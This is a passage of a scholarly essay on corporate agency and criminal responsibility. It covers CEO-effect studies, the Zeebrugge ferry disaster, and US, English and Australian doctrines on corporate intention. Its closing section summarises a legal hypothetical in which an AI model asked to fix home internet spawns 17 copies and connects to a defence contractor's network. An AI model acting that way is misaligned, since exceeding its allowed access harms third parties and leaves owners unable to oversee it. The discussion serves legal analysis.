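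Adding the managers to the statistical model increased the share of variation it explained by a little over four percentage points on average. Managers seemed to matter most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, borrowing and cost-cutting. Older generations of managers were more cautious, and those with MBAs were more aggressive. For individualists, this is evidence that some of what looks like a company's character moves with its managers when they change companies. But most of the differences the model could explain came from the companies and their circumstances.

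In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce looked for a cleaner comparison by studying chief executives who left for reasons unconnected with company policy, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. If chief executives have distinctive styles, unusually large policy changes should follow these departures, though not necessarily in one direction. If half the new chief executives raise investment by 10 per cent and half cut it by 10 per cent, the average change is zero even though every change is large. Fee and colleagues therefore measured how widely the changes varied, and found no more variation than one would normally expect.

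Fee and colleagues did find unusually large changes when the departure had no such outside cause, as when a board dismissed the chief executive. These changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards pick people whose policies the board wants. They also tested Bertrand and Schoar's method by pairing managers at random with companies they had never run. The method still produced apparently significant effects of managers, so its original results are weaker evidence of personal style than they seemed.

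Policies stayed much the same when chance removed the chief executive, which someone who believes in company goals can cite as evidence. The individualist can answer that the owners, the directors and everyone else were still there, and may have appointed a successor who agreed with them. The larger changes after dismissals fit this answer, because those changes followed the wishes of the people who did the hiring. Fee and colleagues' result therefore counts against the idea that a company's goals are its chief executive's, but not against the idea that they are its board's.

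Later research has found that chief executives do make a difference. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used hospital records to study Danish companies whose chief executives were temporarily absent. Profitability and investment suffered, while the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. Because the chief executive usually came back, the result doesn't depend on whom the board chose as a successor. But a company may perform worse while pursuing the same goals, so the result isn't evidence about what companies aim for.

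Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire come closer to testing goals in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022). They compared American and Danish companies before and after the appointment of a manager with a business degree. Within five years, wages were 6 per cent lower than otherwise expected in the United States and 3 per cent lower in Denmark. Workers' share of income fell by 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. Output, investment and employment grew no faster than before. Companies choose whom to hire, which could bias the comparison, but the results were similar when the researchers used the deaths and retirements of earlier managers to reduce this problem.

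They also examined what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports rose for reasons outside its control. Managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with their workers, while managers with business degrees did not, although the latter were no better at increasing sales or profits. This is close to the general test for an effective goal, since companies in similar circumstances responded differently depending on who ran them. It is the best evidence here for the individualist, because sharing profits seemed to be a trait of the company but depended on its manager.

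Those who think firms have goals can point out that the companies went on selling and investing much as before, so a new manager changed how they divided the money but not their other main activities. The effect also came from a type of training that many managers shared, not from any one manager's personality. This is the kind of robustness that List and Spiekermann describe, but the different cases have in common what the managers learned at business school, which is a fact about people.

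None of these studies replaced more than a few members, but a laboratory experiment that Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published in 1961 replaced all of them. Small groups sat in a dark room and judged how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but because of an optical illusion people typically reported about four inches when alone. The experimenters planted confederates who reported about 15 inches, then replaced the members one at a time with new participants. The exaggerated judgements lasted for four or five generations of newcomers after the last confederate left, then faded. The groups were keeping up a judgement rather than pursuing a goal, but the experiment shows that a group's habit can outlast, for a while, everyone who started it. A company's written rules and budgets might preserve a goal for much longer.

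If a company's goal survived a complete change of staff, it could not simply be the personal goal of the people who had left. The new staff might share that goal, so the test would also require hiring people known to want something else. Even then, the goal's survival would not refute Ludwig, because on his account the roles remain and each new holder acts on what the role requires. List and Pettit would expect the same result from a group agent, so a change of staff cannot decide between his account and theirs.

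## Responsibility and law

When a firm does serious harm, people want to know who should answer for it. If only people can make choices, the blame must belong to some of them. But an investigation may find dozens of small failings, none of which seems bad enough to match the harm.

### The responsibility gap

The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had left for the bridge, and the captain had no warning light for them. Captains had asked for such lights, but the company, Townsend Thoresen, had not fitted them. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but no court convicted anyone of causing the deaths.

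List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, discusses the ferry case as an example of a responsibility gap, where the blame that individuals deserve falls short of the harm done. List points out that wanting to fill the gap by blaming the company doesn't show that there is anyone to blame. If people die in a stampede that nobody could have foreseen, and everyone behaved reasonably, the crowd is not to blame either. An individualist could say the same of the ferry case, to the extent that no individual was seriously at fault.

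List therefore needs a reason to treat a company differently from a crowd. On List's account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can judge whether its choices are right and act on those judgements, can get the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. Townsend Thoresen arguably met these conditions, because its board could have barred ferries from sailing until someone confirmed that the doors were shut, its captains had told managers about the problem, and nothing prevented the company from buying the lights.

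A company with no procedure for weighing safety might fail these conditions and so escape blame because it is badly organised. List suggests that governments should license companies for dangerous work only if the companies can show that they have suitable procedures. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that holding a group responsible may encourage it to develop such procedures, much as parents treat teenagers as slightly more responsible than they are to help them become so.

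List also denies that a company's responsibility can always be divided among its members. Suppose nine directors vote by six to three to dump waste in a river. The motion would still have passed if any one of the six had voted against it, so if people are responsible only for the difference they make, none of the six is responsible. A better criterion is that a vote contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of votes that would have been enough to pass the motion. Any five of the six votes would have been enough and four would not, so all six directors contributed.

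That criterion helps less when a board approves a plant that no director wants, because different majorities accept each of the three conditions for building it. If the plant poisons a river, the harm comes from a decision that no director voted for. Each director could have stopped the plant by lying about one condition, but it would be odd to blame them for answering honestly. List would say that the company should answer for the plant because it decided to build it.

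### Who escapes and who pays

The philosopher David Rönnegard argues in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015) that companies are not moral agents, because a company's members, rather than the company itself, control which intentions it has. Manuel Velasquez, who has argued against corporate moral responsibility since the 1980s, also worries that people who have blamed a company may be content to leave the guilty individuals alone.

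Some evidence fits the worry that charging companies lets guilty individuals escape. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 306 American cases between 2001 and 2014 in which prosecutors settled with a company instead of trying it. They charged individuals in only about a third of them. Companies may have paid to protect their executives, or prosecutors may have been unable to find a person who had committed a crime. If the second explanation is right, charging only the company addressed wrongdoing for which no individual could be held criminally responsible.

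In principle, a company's guilt need not reduce anyone else's. If two people rob a bank together, each is fully responsible. List accepts that individuals may also be to blame for carrying out a company's decisions, authorising them or designing the organisation that made them.

Another objection is that punishing a company means punishing innocent people. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. Most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs, although few had worked on Enron's accounts, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, including any who bought their shares after the crime and never profited from it.

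Defenders of corporate responsibility can reply that being harmed by a punishment is different from being blamed. A prisoner's children suffer too, but that doesn't make the prisoner innocent. The prisoner also suffers, however, and it is unclear whether a company can, so punishing a company may hurt only other people. This is a good reason to choose penalties that change the company. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that courts should make convicted companies reform the procedures that led to the crime, instead of fining them. Shareholders would still pay for the reforms, but the reforms would make the company safer for them and the public.

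### Responsible without being conscious

The conditions for agency set out earlier don't require feelings. So even if a company is an agent, it doesn't follow that the company is conscious or that things can go well or badly for it in the way they can for a person or a dog.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if consciousness arises from purely physical processes, the United States is probably conscious, because its citizens exchange information and respond to events in complex ways. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List tentatively disagrees, using integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts work as a single whole. A company's members exchange a few thousand words a day, while the parts of each member's brain constantly exchange far more information. The theory is controversial, so this is only weak evidence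 that companies feel nothing.

Several recent writers on business ethics ask whether something that feels nothing can deserve blame. Amy Sepinwall thinks it can't, because blame is meant to make wrongdoers feel guilty. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can do what guilt leads people to do, which is to recognise that it has broken its own standards, make amends, and change. Stephanie Collins objects in *I, Volkswagen* (2022) that a complicated robot could do this too, and we don't blame robots. Collins argues instead that a company's members are parts of it, so when a manager feels the wrongness of what the company did, the company can, under certain conditions, feel it through that manager. This account lets companies deserve blame, but it makes a company's conscience depend on the people in it, which individualists will welcome.

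Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person. One is convenience, as when the law lets a company own property so that its customers know whom to sue. The other is moral worth, which is why every human being is a legal person. Lawmakers have also given legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, neither of which makes decisions, so legal personality is not evidence of agency. In List's view, agency does not bring full rights either. A company may need a right to a fair trial if courts are to punish it justly, but if it has no welfare of its own, other rights can be justified only by what they do for people.

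### A repair plan that misleads

Courts have to decide whether companies committed offences, many of which require intention or knowledge, and they do this in different ways.

Alder, the imaginary mixer maker, sells a £60 repair plan by telephone. The plan doesn't cover the motor, the part most likely to fail, and Alder's lawyers approved a script in which the seller says so. An operations manager who wanted shorter queues then moved the exclusions to an email that customers receive after paying. A computer program tests wordings for the rest of the script, keeps whichever sells most, and has settled on "five years of parts and labour". Complaints staff assume that a few sellers are careless and refund anyone who says they were misled.

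Under the old script, 50 of every 1,000 callers bought the plan. Now 120 do, but 70 of them buy it only because they wrongly believe it covers the motor. Ten of those 70 complain and get their money back. Alder therefore earns £6,600 per 1,000 callers instead of £3,000, and all of the extra £3,600 comes from people who misunderstood. Nobody at Alder wants customers to misunderstand, and nobody has connected these facts.

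Alder could still face legal action, since many countries let regulators act against misleading sales without proving intention. Whether it could be guilty of an offence such as fraud is a harder question, because such offences require an intention to deceive or something close to it.

### Employees' crimes and combined knowledge in the United States

American federal law makes it easy to convict a company once an employee has committed a crime. In 1909 the Supreme Court accepted that a company is answerable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be junior and even disobeying orders. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction over a purchasing agent's threat to stop buying from a supplier, although the hotel's managers had told him not to make such threats.

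This rule attributes a person's intention to the company, whether or not it fits the company's own goals. If one of Alder's sellers lied about the motor to earn a bonus, Alder could be guilty of fraud even if it had an excellent script. But in the example no seller lies, so there is no employee's crime to attribute to Alder.

Prosecutors may still be able to combine what different employees know. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a customer called James McDonough made 31 large withdrawals from one branch between May 1983 and July 1984, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The bank did not report them. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what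 all its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both.

The appeals court approved this instruction. The offence also had to be wilful, and the court held that the jury could infer this from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Without this reasoning, large companies could avoid knowing things by dividing work so finely that nobody saw the whole.

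Alder's lawyers know that the plan excludes the motor, its sellers know what they tell customers, and its complaints staff know that customers feel misled. Combined, what they know might amount to knowledge that the script misleads people. But intentions don't combine in the same way. One person's wish for shorter queues and another's wish for a bonus do not make a plan to deceive. In 2009 a federal appeals court hearing a fraud case against tobacco companies doubted that combining several employees' states of mind could prove a company's intent to defraud. The collective-knowledge doctrine therefore lets courts attribute to a company knowledge that no individual has, but it doesn't extend to goals that no individual has.

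### From directing minds to senior managers in England

English judges traditionally convicted a company of an offence requiring intention only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed it. That person was usually a director or someone to whom the board had given full control of part of the business. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had charged a customer full price for washing powder it was advertising at a discount. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, one of several hundred, was not the company, so Tesco could blame him for the mistake and avoid conviction.

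The rule favoured large companies, whose directors rarely commit offences in person. In 2018 a judge held that even the chief executive and finance director of Barclays had not been its directing mind in a disputed deal, because the board had kept the final decision. English courts also refused to combine the faults of several people. The prosecution of the ferry company for manslaughter therefore failed in 1990, since no sufficiently senior person had been reckless enough. Parliament responded in 2007 by creating the offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how senior managers organised the company's activities and not on any one person's guilt. The offence covers only deaths that result from gross failures of care, and it does not require the company to have had a goal.

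Parliament has since widened the range of people whose crimes count as the company's. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that from 26 December 2023 a company committed an economic crime, such as fraud, if one of its senior managers did. Another firm, Reed Smith, reports that section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all criminal offences from 29 June 2026. The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to Withers, whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title. A senior manager plays a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or manages those activities.

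Prosecutors don't have to show that the organisation authorised or knew about the crime (Mondaq), and they can still use the old directing-mind rule instead. Hargreaves (2026) warns in *Section 250* that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. A company with exemplary rules could therefore be guilty because a regional head broke them.

The reform makes little difference to Alder as long as none of its senior managers commits a crime. If the head of sales reads the complaints, realises why the new wording sells so well, and dishonestly keeps it to meet a target, then both the head of sales and Alder have probably committed fraud. But by then an individual shares the purpose of misleading customers. The new law covers managers lower in the hierarchy than the old one did, but it still doesn't apply to a goal that no individual holds.

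Since September 2025 it has also been an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud, unless it had reasonable precautions in place. That offence doesn't apply to Alder either, because it requires someone to have committed a fraud that Alder failed to prevent.

### Corporate culture in Australia

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995, prosecutors can show that a company authorised or permitted an offence by proving that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" (quoted in Bant 2025, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). Culture includes rules, policies and practices, whether across the company or in just one part of it. An employee or other representative must still have done the forbidden act, but no individual needs to have had the guilty intention.

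Alder might well have such a culture. It rewards sales, lets a program rewrite the script without legal review, and pays refunds without asking what caused the complaints. A jury could find that these practices led to unlawful sales, which would make Alder guilty even though no individual was. The words "tolerated" and "led to" also cover companies that were merely careless, so a conviction wouldn't show that misleading customers was Alder's goal or even a means to one. Prosecutors have rarely used the provision, perhaps because culture is hard to prove, so courts have had little chance to settle how broadly it applies.

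### Reading a company's intention from its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, argues in her theory of Systems Intentionality that a company's systems of conduct, policies and practices both reveal its state of mind and constitute it. She compares a company to a cook. If someone follows a recipe and produces a cake, we can tell that they meant to bake one without looking into their mind, even if a helper who beat the eggs was daydreaming or hoped the cake would fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but repeatedly produces pancakes and never changes the recipe, we should conclude that they mean to make pancakes.

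On this theory, a company always runs its systems deliberately, but whether it intended a particular result depends on how the system works. The company also knows whatever it must know for the system to work as designed. If it claims that a result was a mistake, for example because a machine broke down or an employee sabotaged the process, it must prove this. The relevant system is the one people actually operate, including what they leave out and how they respond when things go wrong.

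Two judges adopted similar reasoning in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses to students, and the government lent them the fees. A student who stayed enrolled past a certain date owed the government the fee plus 20 per cent, even if they never studied. The college recruited students through agents paid on commission, some of whom misled people or signed up people who couldn't do the course.

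As safeguards, the college's staff telephoned each applicant without the agent present, and the college withdrew students it could not contact before they incurred a debt. Agents found the process difficult and began to send applicants elsewhere. On 7 September 2015 the college dropped both safeguards. It recorded 1,316 enrolments in the previous ten months and 7,324 in the next three. Among enrolments that lasted long enough to create a debt, the share with no log-in to the learning system rose from 27.9 to 86.5 per cent. Monthly revenue from the scheme rose from $326,125 in August to about $18.9 million in December.

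The case concerned unconscionable conduct, a civil wrong, and the college argued that it had not intended its agents to misbehave. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that the High Court of Australia didn't need to find such an intention, because it was enough that the college had taken advantage of a known problem. They accepted that intending misconduct is different from intending to earn more while misconduct is common. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and inferred from the design of the college's system that the college had intended to raise its profit by exposing students to exploitation.

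Justice Edelman gave the fullest account of how a system can have an intention. People intend their means as well as their ends. A fugitive who boards a plane from London to Manchester intends to go to Manchester, even if they don't want to be there. Similarly, the college did not want unsuitable students for their own sake, but its revised system made money by enrolling them. The regulator therefore didn't have to prove that any individual had chosen this means. About $46 million of the $54 million in fees came from enrolments with no log-in, which supports Edelman's reading.

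The college's managers, however, had discussed the risks, and one had urged the chief executive to keep the safeguards. A court could have reached the same result by looking only at what those people knew and did. The judges' reasoning also covers cases in which no individual has the relevant intention, but this case did not test that part of it. Bant thinks that two more of the seven judges arguably agreed with Gordon's analysis, and that the reasoning isn't limited to unconscionable conduct. It is not yet clear whether Australian courts will extend it to crimes such as fraud.

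The theory seems designed for cases like Alder. Alder's system has repeatedly earned £3,600 per 1,000 callers from people who misunderstand, and it has not changed in response to complaints. On Edelman's reasoning, the system makes money by misleading customers, so Alder intends to mislead them. But Edelman describes systems built with the authority of senior people, and Alder's managers authorised the program without approving its wording. Bant objects to requiring formal approval, because executives could then plead ignorance of practices that had gone on for years.

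Bant's emphasis on repetition could lead a court to mistake a side effect for a means, since a side effect, such as the noise of a factory's lorries at night, can also be regular and go uncorrected for years. To distinguish them, a court could apply the usual test of changing the circumstances. If a regulator banned the phrase "five years of parts and labour" and the program found another wording that sold just as well because it misled people in a new way, that would be strong evidence that the system depended on misunderstanding. The evidence would be weaker if sales fell back to 50 and stayed there.

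Of these approaches, Systems Intentionality comes closest to capturing a goal that no individual holds. It doesn't settle whether companies are really agents. Edelman calls a corporation a construct and would treat its system as though it were a natural person. Someone who regards group agents as a useful fiction could accept that. Bant, however, describes the company as engaging with the world in a "real" way.

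### Companies run by AI agents

A guilty individual is even harder to find when AI agents, in the AI researchers' sense, make the decisions. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI model improve their home internet connection. The model makes 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and a mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that authorised the connection.

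Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. The first is connecting each action to a human who may be liable for it. The second is identifying lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can deter AI agents directly when their owners can't supervise everything they do. A fine deters only if it falls on whoever has the goal that led to the offence, and punishing one copy of an AI agent may not deter the others.

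Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and a changing set of AI agents would run. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, which its AI manager could share with other AI agents for limited purposes, such as spending up to a certain amount. The certificate would make every action traceable to the A-corp's owners.

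Arbel and colleagues expect coherent goals to emerge without anyone imposing them. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a manager will be careful to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail. They expect the surviving A-corps to respond to the threat of damages as ordinary companies do, even if no AI agent in them cares about the law.

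There are reasons to doubt this. Competition can preserve firms with lucky habits as well as firms with coherent goals. Choosing members with the same goals also may not be enough, since Shen and colleagues' consultancies proposed loans that a single copy of the same model had refused to recommend. An A-corp's owners could therefore check each AI agent separately and still be surprised by what the agents do together.

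Chesterman opposes making AI systems legal persons for now, because their makers could use them to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents but had no assets, its victims would get no compensation. This objection is weaker for an A-corp, which has identifiable owners and can hold assets, but an owner could still give it few assets and withdraw its profits. Chesterman would allow corporate structures for AI systems if any limits on liability were transparent, and recommends requiring those responsible to set money aside for possible harm.

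Some existing rules on intention would fit A-corps better than others. If Alder's managers were all AI agents, English prosecutors would find no senior manager to convict, because the law requires a senior manager to be a human individual, and American prosecutors would find no employee. A court that followed Bant could still examine the system, since Bant's theory already covers automated tools, and the court might have better evidence than usual. The certificates would show which AI agents had changed the script, what permission they had, and whether any of them had changed it back after customers complained.
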